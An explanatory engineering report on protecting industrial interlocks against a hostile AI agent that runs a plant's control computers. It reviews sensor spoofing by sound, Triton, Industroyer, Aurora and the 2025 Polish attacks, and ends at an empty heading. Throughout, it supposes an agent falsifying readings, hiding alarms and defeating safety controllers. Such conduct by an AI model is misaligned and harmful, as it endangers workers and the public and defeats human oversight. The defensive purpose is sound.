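For sensors already in use, the researchers proposed two software changes. The device can take measurements at random moments, or take them in pairs half a vibration cycle apart so that the errors cancel. These changes address only the sampling weakness. A more tolerant amplifier and a better filter would address both weaknesses but require a new sensor. Sound-absorbing foam takes up space that small devices rarely have.

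### A phone that misled its own sensor

The bench tests and the Fitbit experiment used separate loudspeakers, as an attacker in the same room might. In another experiment, Trippel and colleagues used only a phone's own speaker. They ran an app on a Samsung Galaxy S5 that controlled a toy car according to the phone's tilt, then played a specially prepared file from a separate audio app. The phone stayed upright and still, but its accelerometer registered tilting, and the car drove forwards, stopped and reversed.

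A machine's own software can therefore produce a false reading by physical means. The audio app needed only ordinary permission to play sound, because the speaker and the accelerometer shared a case. It did not write to the sensor, its firmware or the steering app. The attack still required a sensor with the amplifier weakness and a sound file prepared for it.

Bolton, Rampazzi and colleagues, in *Blue Note* (2018), found that sound from a computer's built-in speakers could cause persistent hard disk errors. The Hacker News (2018) reports that one Dell laptop froze after 45 seconds of such sound from its own speaker and crashed after 125. Many disks also have a shock sensor that moves the read/write head to a safe position when the computer is dropped. Threatpost quotes the researchers' finding that ultrasound caused false alarms in this sensor. A false alarm leaves the disk in its safe state,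 so this attack interrupted the computer's work without removing the protection.

Under the threat model, the agent can operate every speaker, fan and motor in its machine. None of these experiments defeated an industrial interlock, and a heavy pressure switch should be much harder to shake than a phone's accelerometer. But a designer who checks only which components the computer can write to would have judged the phone safe, so the check also has to cover anything the computer can move, heat or vibrate near the sensor.

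### Sensors of different physical kinds

Sensors that work on different physical principles are difficult to mislead all at once. For example, a sound that shakes an accelerometer will probably not affect a thermometer. However, researchers now study attacks by radio, sound and light, as Fu describes in *Wicked Bizarre Physics of Sensor Security* (2024).

The benefit depends on how the interlock combines the readings. Suppose three sensors monitor the same hazard. The interlock can trip when any one of them passes its limit, when two do, or only when all three do:

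| Rule for tripping | False high readings needed to stop a safe machine | False normal readings needed to hide a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 1 | 3 |
| Any two sensors | 2 | 2 |
| All three sensors | 3 | 1 |

The middle rule is a reasonable compromise for random faults, because one broken sensor can neither stop the machine nor hide a danger. A designer who expects a deliberate attack has more reason to choose the first rule, because an attacker then has to mislead all three sensors to keep a dangerous machine running. But this rule causes more needless shutdowns, and the owner may be tempted to relax it if they become expensive.

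Adding more sensors of the same kind gives much less protection. Langner infers that each cascade at Natanz had 21 pressure controllers, and notes that the attackers could use the same tactic on all of them because the products and logic were the same. Different kinds of sensor also fail together if their signals all pass through one computer, since a program there can falsify every reading. This is another common-cause failure, and a data centre would be exposed to it if it sent its power and temperature readings through one monitoring system.

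Some hazards can be detected in time by only a few kinds of sensor, because a second physical effect may appear too late. For example, a thick steel vessel can take minutes to warm up after the reaction inside has run out of control, so a sensor that measures the vessel's temperature may detect the danger but trip too late to prevent harm.

### Influence through the process itself

Machines in a plant also affect each other through the liquid, gas or heat that passes between them. Krotofil (2017) demonstrated this in *Evil Bubbles*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, using a valve and a pump that had no electronic connection. She used the valve to restrict the water entering the pump, which lowered the pressure at the pump's inlet until bubbles of vapour formed. These bubbles collapse violently inside a pump and gradually wear away the metal.

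The pump had no software to attack. In her abstract, Krotofil argues that safety systems on isolated networks and analogue equipment can be influenced in the same way, and that engineers should therefore extend their safety zones into the physical process. Her demonstration concerned damage to a pump, not a defeated interlock, but it supports the concern that a computer could change the conditions around an interlock's sensor, for example by running a fan near a thermometer. Moving the sensor to the point of danger removes much of this risk, if the sensor fits and can survive there.

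Physical connections can also work against an attacker. Krotofil's earlier plan to slowly ruin a chemical plant's catalyst failed because suppressing the digital alarms did not stop the physical disturbance, which spread through the plant and set off further alarms and a safety shutdown. Fox Business' *Evil, Metal-Destroying Bubbles Are Hackers' New Best Friends* reports that the disturbance reached equipment she had not attacked, some of which was not on a network.

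The same connections allow plausibility checks, which compare readings that are physically related. In the pump demonstration, Krotofil forged a valve position and a flow reading of 53 gallons per minute to hide the restriction. But given the pump's known characteristics, the pressure it was adding to the water corresponded to a flow of only 21 or 22 gallons per minute, so the pressure and flow readings could not both be right. She also showed that the forged flow reading lacked the small fluctuations of the real one.

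A replayed recording is harder to catch this way. If the attacker records all the sensors at the same time, the readings agree with each other and fluctuate naturally because they were all true when recorded. Defenders can detect the replay by comparing it with an independent sensor outside the recording, or by making a small change to the process and checking whether the readings respond. If the recording loops, exact repetition might also reveal it. All these checks must run on a computer that the attacker does not control, or the attacker can falsify their results too.

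Plausibility checks have to allow for sensor errors and normal changes in the plant, so small falsifications can pass. Narrower tolerances catch more of them but cause more false alarms. A check may also detect a contradiction without showing which reading is false. For an interlock, the safest response to any serious contradiction is to trip, provided that stopping is safe.

In 2017, Krotofil considered complex attacks of this kind unlikely to become common soon. They require precise engineering, and an attacker often cannot tell whether the hidden damage is happening. She described feedback about the damage as the most critical part of an attack and the hardest to obtain. She was discussing human attackers, whereas an agent that runs the plant's control computer would already receive many of the readings it needed, though not those from sensors wired only to the interlock.

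### Trips that need no reading

Some protections work without electronic sensor readings. An independent timer can cut a machine's power after a fixed period, whatever the readings are. Mechanical trips, such as a relief valve that pressure pushes open, respond directly to the hazard, so software has no reading to falsify. A dead-man switch stops the machine when nobody renews its permission to run, and a person can also press an emergency stop. But both depend on human judgment, and someone misled by false readings can renew the permission or fail to press the button.

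A timer protects only against dangers that develop more slowly than its interval. If a vessel can overheat in ten minutes, an hourly shutdown will usually come too late. At Tyler, even an interval of one second would have been too long. Shorter intervals help, but each stop interrupts useful work, and in some processes stopping is itself dangerous. Whoever decides when it is safe to restart the machine will still need a reading they can trust.

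## Attacks on industrial safety controllers and protective relays

An accurate reading protects a plant only if the device that acts on it also works. In refineries and chemical plants, that device is often a safety controller. On the electricity grid, it is often a protective relay, which disconnects equipment when a fault occurs. Most new models of both are small computers. Intruders have targeted such devices in Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and Poland. In a US government test, commands to a circuit breaker wrecked a generator.

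### What a safety controller does

When a reading passes its limit, a safety controller may stop a rotating machine, turn off the heating or shut off a gas supply. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, the controller's actuators usually prevent the ordinary control system from keeping the process running.

Designers also plan for the controller's own failure. Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers contain three processor modules that run the same program and vote on every output. If one module's output differs from that of the other two, the controller takes that module out of service. In many safety controllers, the circuits that drive the actuators also switch to a safe state if all the processors fail.

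Voting among the three modules works well against random faults, but an attacker who changes the program in all three can cause a common-cause failure, in which they all produce the same wrong output.

### Separate networks and how they became connected

Industry keeps the safety controller separate from the ordinary control system because the safety controller has to catch failures of that system, among other dangers. But complete isolation is inconvenient, because engineers load programs onto the safety controller from an engineering station, typically an ordinary PC, and plant managers want its data. Many owners therefore put the two systems on the same network, which saves wiring and lets operators see all the readings together. Dragos writes that many sites also let engineers log in remotely from their office computers. An intruder who steals an engineer's password may then be able to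 reach the safety controller through the control network. Some owners don't know about all the connections.

Dragos compares several arrangements:

| Arrangement | What an attacker on the control network can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | Attack the safety controller directly | Little protection |
| Firewall that only lets data be read | Read data, but needs a flaw in the firewall to change anything | Engineers must go to the safety workstation in person |
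| One-way data link | Receive data but send nothing back | Extra equipment |
| Completely separate network | Nothing over the network | The control system loses useful safety readings |

A firewall is a computer whose software may have flaws. A one-way link is stronger because it has no hardware for carrying data back. Having to walk to the safety workstation is a minor inconvenience, since engineers should need to change safety programs much less often than ordinary control programs.

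### Triton at Petro Rabigh

Triton was the first known malware to target a safety controller directly. In 2017, intruders used it at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), a case study based on public sources, reports that the intruders had entered the company's network by May through a badly configured firewall. Late that month, they used a stolen administrator login to reach an engineering workstation. They then installed Triton on the plant's Triconex controllers.

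In early June, the intruders accidentally tripped one controller and stopped the refinery. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory but found nothing very unusual, according to E&E News. They blamed a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after about a week. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the later shutdown, said the June inquiry covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity (CyberScoop, *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented*, 2019). The intruders kept their access for another two months.

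On the evening of 4 August, six infected controllers began a safety shutdown, although the control-room staff saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. Investigators found that the code on the controllers' redundant processors had failed a validation check. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the outage lasted ten days and the plant lost about $938,000 in revenue. This time Gutmanis found the attack tools on an engineering workstation.

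Neither shutdown caused physical damage, but Triton let an attacker read and change a controller's memory and run new code on it, according to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), a US government analysis that calls the malware HatMan. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that Triton used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products, but ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a government advisory, lists two flaws in the controller's firmware that Triton targeted.

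Disabling a safety controller does not cause an accident unless something else makes the process dangerous. CISA thought the intruders had very likely also developed an attack on the ordinary control system, but nobody has publicly identified one, so their final aim remains uncertain. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022), an indictment accuses a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute of helping to design Triton so that the refinery could run unsafely while appearing normal. No court has tested that accusation. FireEye, the security company that Petro Rabigh hired, had earlier linked the intrusion to the same institute with high confidence, but said it had no specific evidence of who built Triton itself.

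### The key switch

A Triconex controller has a physical key switch. The controller is supposed to refuse changes to its program when the key is set to "run" and accepts them when it is set to "program". Petro Rabigh had left the key on "program" while the plant was operating. ICS-CERT states that Triton could install itself only in that position, and E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers left that way. Turning the key to "run" would therefore have kept this malware out, since software could not have turned the key back.

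However, the key protected a controller only until the malware was installed. After that, CISA found, the controller accepted the attacker's commands whatever the key's position. This suggests that the controller's firmware enforces the key's setting, and that the key does not physically disconnect the memory. The lock slider on an SD card has a similar weakness. Triton's changes existed only in the controller's working memory, so a full reset would have removed them.

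Automation World's *Triton Gone Wild* quotes Schneider Electric's argument that other customers were unlikely to face an imminent threat, because the malware needed a particular older controller model and firmware version, access to the safety network, and a key in the wrong position. These conditions did make Triton hard to reuse elsewhere. They are less reassuring about safety controllers in general, because the plant had day-to-day control over only the key and the network connection, and it had left the key in the wrong position and the network accessible.

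The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), a notice to industry, recommends locking the cabinets, isolating safety networks, using a one-way link for any data that has to leave them, and checking the keys regularly. It also recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is in the "program" position. The alarm would show when an engineer had forgotten to turn the key back, but an agent that controls the screens could hide it, so a lamp wired directly to the switch would be safer.

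Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older controllers were still in use. Newer models also require a digital certificate from anyone who reprograms them. CISA calls this a stop-gap at best, because the certificates are stored on the engineering workstation, where an intruder could use them too. An intruder working through software cannot use a physical key that an engineer carries.

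### Whether the fail-safe design worked

Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* argues that the safety system "responded appropriately" by stopping the plant. There is a good case for this, because a safety controller should trip when its program is no longer reliable, whether the cause is a broken chip or an intruder. If the Triconex controllers had kept operating after the failed check, the refinery would have kept running with safety equipment that attackers had altered.

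The argument that the intrusion was exposed by luck is that the validation check caught a mistake the intruders could have corrected. The FBI attributes the anomaly to software bugs in Triton, and E&E News' sources believed that the intruders had meant to stay hidden until they were ready to strike. CISA describes tests in which a version with the known bugs fixed ran new code on a controller.

Both trips resulted from faults in the controllers, while the refinery itself seems to have been running normally. The trips therefore don't show whether an infected controller would still have tripped if the pressure or temperature had become dangerous.

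The design limited the consequences of the intruders' mistakes, but the plant was lucky that they made any. Fail-safe design still has some value beyond this case, because tampering with unfamiliar equipment often goes wrong, and an error on a fail-safe machine tends to stop the plant and give engineers a reason to investigate. Dragos considers a shutdown the easiest result for an attacker to cause. Physical damage is much harder, because the attacker has to know the process in detail and find a point where no other safeguard would prevent the damage.

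But a trip exposes an intruder only if someone looks for one, and nobody did in June. An agent that already ran the plant's control system would also skip much of the route the intruders had to take. A designer who expects an agent as skilled as the threat model describes should not count on similar bugs to trip the controllers.

### Industroyer and protective relays

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on part of the grid and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, such as a short circuit. It usually does this by sending current to the breaker, so a relay that has stopped working leaves the breaker closed. This is the opposite of de-energise-to-trip. Grid companies have a reason to accept this design, because a needless disconnection could cut off customers, but it lets an attacker remove the protection just by disabling the relay.

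On 17 December 2016, malware called Industroyer, or CrashOverride, caused a blackout in Kyiv. It disconnected about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the city's power consumption, for an hour, according to OT Security Notes' *Industroyer* (2026), a set of lecture notes. An attack on Ukraine's grid a year earlier had caused outages of up to six hours. But Industroyer was the first malware to disrupt a grid semi-autonomously, according to *Anatomy of an attack* (2018).

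Industroyer opened breakers to cut the power, and also had components for deleting files and attacking protective relays. SecurityWeek reports that the relay component was designed to exploit a known vulnerability in Siemens relays. Dragos later reassessed the attack and concluded that the blackout was only a first step, and that the attackers intended to disable the protective equipment in the final phase to make physical destruction possible, but that part of the attack failed.

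The order of the steps makes sense if the attackers wanted to cause damage. A relay does little while the power is off, but if operators reconnect the lines with the relay disabled, a fault could send a large current through equipment with nothing to interrupt it. In Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, Joe Slowik, the Dragos analyst behind the reassessment, said that the tools and their sequence "strongly indicate" a larger aim than a blackout of a few hours.

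Slowik's case rests on inference, and disabled relays might also have slowed the repairs, which was the purpose of the file-deleting component. The attackers' intent is less clear than the outcome. They gained control of breakers and blacked out part of a city, but their attack on the relays failed. Because it failed through their own mistakes, it is weak evidence that the relays could have withstood a competent attack.

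### The Aurora test

The Aurora test showed that an attacker may be able to destroy a machine by operating a breaker outside it. The US Department of Energy's Idaho laboratory carried out the test in March 2007 on a 3.8-megavolt-ampere diesel generator, according to GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015). The power research institute EPRI says the testers repeatedly opened the breaker between the generator and the grid and reclosed it when the two were out of step. The mechanical stress eventually damaged the generator.

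The voltage on the grid rises and falls many times a second, and a generator has to match that rhythm before it connects. If the breaker closes at the wrong moment, the grid jerks the heavy rotor towards its own rhythm and puts great strain on the shaft. A synchronism check is a kind of interlock that is supposed to prevent this by allowing the breaker to close only when the generator and the grid match closely enough.

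Engineers disagree about whether that interlock was working in the test. GE Digital Energy says that the breaker operated without a synchronism check, and that the experiment assumed an attacker had already defeated it. Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* says instead that independent consultants had configured the protection to industry standards, and that all the usual devices were switched on, including synchronism checks and vibration sensors.

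If GE Digital Energy is right, Aurora shows what can happen after an attacker disables an interlock, and the remedy is to protect the synchronism check and its settings. The problem is worse if Control Global is right that the standard protection worked as configured and the generator still failed.

SEL, which makes protective relays, says that generator protection tolerates small, brief mismatches because disconnecting a generator at every disturbance would make the supply less reliable. An Aurora attack is intended to cause damage within that tolerance. SEL's explanation is consistent with Control Global's account.

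Closing a breaker out of step can ruin a generator. Control Global notes that operators had done this by accident before the test and called it a "million-dollar mistake". Software that can operate a breaker may therefore be able to damage a generator without changing anything inside the generator. The Therac-25's remaining hardware interlocks had a similar gap, since they did not protect against harmful commands.

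### The December 2025 attacks in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplied heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity response team, describes the attacks as purely destructive. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the units that let the grid company monitor and control each site remotely. The sites kept generating electricity, and the grid remained stable.

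In two cases, the attackers also deleted files that Hitachi protective relays needed, so the relays shut down and could not restart. The attackers got in through a default account that would have been disabled if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations.

The relays disabled in the Polish attacks are the clearest recent example of protection that does not fail safe. Tampering stopped the plant at Petro Rabigh, but the Polish attacks did not interrupt generation. CERT Polska reports no equipment damage from the loss of the relays, and a site may have other protection. But if a fault had occurred that only the disabled relay could detect, there would have been no trip.

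At the large heat plant, security software detected and blocked malware that would have destroyed data. The attackers did disrupt a smaller heat and power plant that served 50,000 residents. CERT Polska first disclosed that attack in August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The attackers stopped several ordinary industrial controllers and set a password to keep the staff from restarting them. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

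The attackers had reached this plant from a wind farm. Both sites were connected to a private mobile data network managed by the grid company, and a configuration mistake let any device on that network contact any other. The wind farm used the restricted type of link that the grid company required for its control data, but nobody had set rules for the administrative interface of the router that carried the data. The attackers used that router to enter the private network. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that used such a network to reach industrial equipment. It found that the same configuration is common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad.

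Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska links the attackers' infrastructure to Static Tundra, a group that The Hacker News describes as connected to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group. CERT Polska also concluded that a language model had probably written much of the script that destroyed files at the manufacturing company. The script overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but this was slower than overwriting everything.

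The Polish findings show that attackers still reach industrial equipment through default passwords and forgotten connections, but none describes an attack like Triton on a safety controller. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* contains advice from CISA and the US Department of Energy to change default passwords immediately and to require suppliers to do the same. CERT Polska advises companies to block direct contact between devices on private mobile networks and, if they cannot verify a network's security, to trust it no more than the internet.

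Those measures do little against an agent that already runs the plant's control computers, because it has legitimate passwords and is inside the firewall. The useful measures are then those that software cannot reverse, such as a key kept in the "run" position or a one-way link out of the safety network.

CERT Polska also urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The smaller heat plant was undergoing maintenance on 29 December, and its managers at first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of similar events elsewhere. By then, resetting the controllers had erased their logs, and Siemens confirmed that the logs were unrecoverable.

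## Mechanical and hard-wired protection

Triton could attack a safety controller because the controller runs a program. Many older protections have no program; a spring, metal strip or thin wire reacts directly to pressure, heat or current and stops the machine. Software cannot change the level at which this happens, though it can still push the machine up to that level.

### Springs, metal strips and wires

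A thermal cut-out opens a circuit when something gets too hot. One common type contains a disc of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts. As the disc warms it bends, and at a certain temperature it snaps into a new shape and pushes two contacts apart. If a heater's current runs through those contacts, the heater turns off. Some cut-outs close again when they cool, and others stay open until a person presses a button. A thermal fuse contains a material that melts, and someone then has to replace the fuse. Faulty software can keep a heater cycling near the limit indefinitely if the cut-out closes by itself, so the other types are safer.

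An ordinary fuse is a thin wire that heats up when current flows through it. Doubling the current produces four times the heat, and if the current stays too high, the wire melts and breaks the circuit. A short circuit can melt it in a few thousandths of a second, but a slight overload may take minutes. A fuse gives no protection against a machine that does something harmful while drawing a normal current.

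In a relief valve, a spring holds a disc over an opening in a pressure vessel. The valve opens when the pressure multiplied by the disc's area exceeds the force of the spring. If the area is 10 square centimetres and the spring pushes with 1,000 newtons, the valve opens at 1,000,000 pascals, about ten times atmospheric pressure, and the contents escape to a safe place. Some valves have a screw that adjusts the spring, but it must be turned by hand. The engineering consultancy Kenexis jokes in *There are dozens of ways to overpressure a distillation column…* that no computer virus it knows of can change "the physical properties of a spring".

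*Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019) describes two single-use alternatives to a relief valve. A rupture disc is a thin piece of metal that tears at a set pressure. It costs much less than a relief valve, but it leaves the vessel open once it tears. A buckling pin holds a valve in position until the force on the valve bends the pin. It acts faster than a disc or a relief valve, and workers can replace it without taking the pipes apart.

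A mechanical overspeed trip protects a turbine, which can spin too fast if its load suddenly disappears. A spring holds a small weight in the rotating shaft. The force needed to keep the weight in place rises with the square of the speed, so a shaft turning 10% too fast needs 21% more force. Above a certain speed, the spring can't hold the weight, which moves outwards and hits a lever. The lever releases a latch, and a second spring shuts the steam valve.

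### Emergency-stop circuits

Large motors usually get their power through a contactor, a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed against a spring. In a simple emergency-stop circuit, the electromagnet's current runs through the stop button. Pressing the button forces its contacts apart and stops the current. The spring then opens the contactor, and the motor loses power. This is a de-energise-to-trip circuit, so a broken wire also stops the motor.

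The stop button stays down until someone releases it. Releasing it does not restart the motor, because the electromagnet's current also runs through a small contact on the contactor, which opened when the button was pressed. Someone has to press a separate start button. If the machine's computer can give the start command instead, it can restart the motor as soon as a person releases the stop button.

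A very high current can weld a contactor's contacts together, and the spring may then be too weak to separate them. Dangerous machines therefore often have two contactors in series. Small contacts linked mechanically to the main ones can prevent a restart if either contactor is stuck.

Cutting the power immediately is not always the quickest way to stop. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time without power, whereas its motor could brake it in seconds. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

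| Category | What happens | Permitted as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors and other drives lose power immediately | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the drives lose power | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control, and the drives keep their power | No |

A category 0 stop does not depend on the computer. In a category 1 stop, the computer may control the braking, and an agent could choose not to brake. A separate hardware timer therefore has to cut the power after a fixed delay, whatever the computer does. The designer has to assume that the machine runs at full power until then.

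ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, an emergency stop must be available at all times and must start with a single human action. The stop must last until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. Where several buttons stop different parts of a plant, people must be able to see which part each one stops. The sensor manufacturer Leuze adds that the button must be red on a yellow background.

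The ISO (1996) edition requires the emergency stop to override all other functions in every operating mode, without disabling equipment for freeing trapped people. That requirement suits a machine whose software may be hostile. But the standard specifies what the stop must do, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) leaves the electrical design to IEC 60204-1. A stop button can therefore comply even if its signal passes through a programmable safety controller before reaching the contactor.

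### The HP LaserJet experiment

In 2011, while studying printer security, Salvatore Stolfo and Ang Cui of Columbia University tested a thermal cut-out against hostile firmware. *When Firmware Modifications Attack* (Cui, Costello and Stolfo, 2013) reports that most HP LaserJet printers accepted firmware updates through the same channel as print jobs. An attacker could hide new firmware in an ordinary document, and printing the document installed it. The researchers found more than 90,000 vulnerable printers that anyone could reach over the internet.

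A laser printer has a fuser, a heated part that melts toner onto the paper. Scientific American's *Printers Can Be Hacked to Catch Fire* reports that one of the altered firmware versions made the fuser overheat. The paper turned brown and smoked, but a thermal switch shut the printer down before a fire started, according to SC Media.

HP (2011) acknowledged the vulnerability but called the speculation about fires false. It said that LaserJets have a "thermal breaker" to prevent the fuser from overheating or causing a fire, and that this breaker "cannot be overcome by a firmware change". The demonstration supports HP on the main point, since the researchers controlled the heater through firmware and the breaker still cut it off. But this is evidence only about the printer they used, and GMA Network reports that the researchers believed other printers might catch fire. An engineer could settle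 the question for any model by checking whether the heater's current runs through the breaker.

The switch prevented a fire, but the paper had already scorched, and GMA Network writes that the shutdown in effect made the printer destroy itself. An attacker could have used the safety device to disable an office's printers.

eWeek's *HP Closes Firmware Flaw, Says No Reports of Exploits* (2011) reports that HP released new firmware just before Christmas. Two months later, Cui and colleagues estimated that owners had installed it on only about 1% of the printers. Some models now accepted only signed firmware, but signed code can still contain mistakes. Of the 373 firmware files the researchers analysed, 80.4% contained third-party software with known vulnerabilities. The thermal switch needed no update, and its protection did not depend on HP finding every mistake.

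### The probability of random failure

Protective devices that run no software can still fail when valves stick, springs corrode or contacts weld. Engineers measure this risk as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a device does not work when it is needed. Many such failures stay hidden until someone tests the device.

Suppose a protection fails dangerously at a rate of one failure per million hours, written λ, and someone tests it once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours. Just after a successful test, the probability that it has failed is zero. Just before the next test it is λT, or 0.00876. The average over the year is half of that:

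one channel: λT / 2 = 0.0044

That is about one failure in 230 demands. If a second, identical channel could also stop the machine alone, and the two failed independently, the probability that both had failed at time t would be (λt)². Its average over the year would be (λT)² / 3, or about 0.000026, about 170 times lower than with one channel.

Identical channels are never fully independent, because the same damp, dirt or bad batch of parts can ruin both. Engineers allow for this by assuming that some fraction of failures, written β, hits both channels at once. With β at 5%, the result is:

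two channels: ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2 = 0.000023 + 0.000219 = 0.00024

The second channel now makes the protection only about 18 times better, because common-cause failures, which are 5% of each channel's failures, account for 90% of the remaining risk.

All these figures assume that failures happen at random. The rate λ comes from experience with parts that wear out, and the formula spreads the failures evenly over the year. An attacker who can reach a part that both channels share can disable both at once, just when the machine needs them. Neither λ nor β reflects whether an attacker can reach that part.

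Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) draw the same conclusion for industrial plants in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*. They would use random failure figures only for safeguards that an attacker cannot reach digitally, and give "no or low credit" to the others.

Calculations that assume independent failures can greatly underestimate the risk from an attacker. In an invented example, the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years. A safety controller fails to respond one time in a hundred, and so does a relief valve. If the failures are independent, the vessel bursts about once in 100,000 years. But an attacker who controls both the process and the safety controller can raise the pressure at any time and stop the controller from responding. Only the relief valve then protects the vessel, and it has a one in a hundred chance of being stuck.

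The valve also has to be large enough. Wright and colleagues note that hazard studies often discard scenarios that need several independent failures, because such coincidences are very rare. But an attacker can cause those failures at the same time. A valve that can release the gas from any one failure may be too small for several at once, even though software can't alter the valve.

### Finding safeguards that code cannot reach

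Most chemical plants already have a list of the accidents their engineers worry about. In a process hazard analysis, a team goes through the plant section by section, asks what could cause problems such as high pressure or low flow, and records the consequences and safeguards. US rules require plants with significant hazards to do this analysis and renew it every five years.

Marszal and McGlone's security PHA (process hazard analysis) review adds a few questions to that list. For each accident, the reviewer asks whether someone who had taken over the control system could cause it. A computer-controlled valve that closes at the wrong time counts, but a worker opening a hand-cranked valve does not. The reviewer then asks whether the attacker could also defeat each safeguard. Programmable safety controllers count as vulnerable, and so do operators' responses to alarms, because an attacker can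 hide the alarm. If at least one safeguard cannot be hacked, the reviewer moves on to the next accident. Otherwise the plant needs either a new safeguard that cannot be hacked or a level of cybersecurity that matches the consequences.

Engineers sometimes call these reviews "spring studies", because so many of the safeguards that pass rely on a spring. Marszal and McGlone say an attacker with full access to the control room of a plant that passes could stop production but not cause physical damage. ISA, the automation engineers' society that published their book, has also issued a technical report with a similar procedure.

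Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a case where a spring-loaded device would not help. A reactor uses hydrogen to remove impurities from a chemical, and the reaction gives off heat. Cool hydrogen fed between the stages keeps the temperature down. If that flow stops, the reaction speeds up and produces more heat, which speeds it up further until the vessel or its pipes fail. An attacker could close the hydrogen valve, hide the alarms and freeze the safety controller's output. A relief valve would not stop the reaction, and a stronger vessel would not help because the temperature has no upper limit.

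If the worst result is a fire that kills one person, Marszal assigns the second of four security levels, which the plant can reach with familiar measures. If the release could poison people outside the plant, the review requires the fourth level, which most plants could not reach without difficult and expensive changes. Instead of making those changes, Marszal adds an analogue copy of the safety function. A separate sensor sends the reactor temperature as an electric current to a relay, which compares it with a limit. If the reactor gets too hot, the relay cuts power to the shutdown valve, which closes.

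The relay's contact is in series with the safety controller's output, so the controller cannot hold the valve open once the relay has acted. The relay and the controller still use the same valve, so both fail if it sticks. The sensor's transmitter also has to be truly analogue, because a digital one with adjustable calibration would bring back the weakness Langner suspected at Natanz.

The review's rule that one unreachable safeguard is enough seems too lenient against a persistent attacker. It may leave a single relief valve as the only protection, and that valve could fail at random. For the worst accidents, a second safeguard of a different kind would be worth the cost. Reviewers also need to check the actual device, because the book's list of safe types includes motor-monitoring relays, and some modern ones contain processors and network connections.

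The US Department of Energy supports a broader approach called cyber-informed engineering. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* lists questions for engineers to ask at each stage of a system's life, but doesn't set a fixed procedure. Engineers using this approach prefer to remove a hazard, substitute something safer or build in an engineered control rather than rely on written policies, which the laboratory rates as cheaper but less effective.

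Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, divide engineered controls into three types. An engineer can replace digital logic with a physical mechanism, run a physical mechanism alongside the digital one, or add a physical limit beyond the digital one. Their example is a motor drive that technicians configure through software. Using a drive with small physical switches instead would put those settings out of an attacker's reach, and a plain motor starter would have fewer settings to attack.

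Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, which describes a database of cyber-informed engineering controls, says that they act at both "physical and algorithmic levels". An algorithm that rejects implausible commands helps against an intruder who can only send commands, but Lampe and Gold accept that such defences remain vulnerable to attacks on the logic itself. Under the threat model, only the physical controls count as protection.

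### Strong links and weak links

Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design US nuclear weapons, had to build protection that would hold in unforeseen accidents. Donnell (2011) explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that early safety arguments relied on untested assumptions, such as that soldered joints would come apart and break the circuit. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. Neither exploded, but the accident showed that an accidental drop can closely resemble an intended one. Later tests showed that switches and wiring behaved unpredictably in severe conditions and could let electricity through.

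Sandia's answer combines strong links and weak links. A strong link is a tough switch that keeps electrical energy away from the components needed for a nuclear explosion. It lets the energy through only after receiving a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A weak link is a component the weapon needs to work, and it fails permanently under conditions, such as intense heat, that the strong link can withstand. As a fire gets worse, the weapon therefore stops working before the strong link fails.

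The designers rely on basic properties, such as a material's melting point, to make the parts fail in the right order, so they do not have to predict the fire. The US requires that the probability of a nuclear explosion be no more than one in a million per accident. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, writes that passive safety features make it possible to claim such figures with only limited testing. Strong links are small, and Sandia Lab News (2013) describes workers assembling them by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers.

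Ordinary machines can use the same principle. An engineer can choose a fuse that melts before the current is high enough to weld a contactor shut, so the circuit opens even in a fault that would destroy the contactor. The special signal is a less useful model for interlocks against hostile software, because Donnell defines its principle as using energy or information that will not be duplicated "inadvertently", which concerns accidents. Sandia treats deliberate misuse as a separate problem with its own controls.

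### Costs of simple devices

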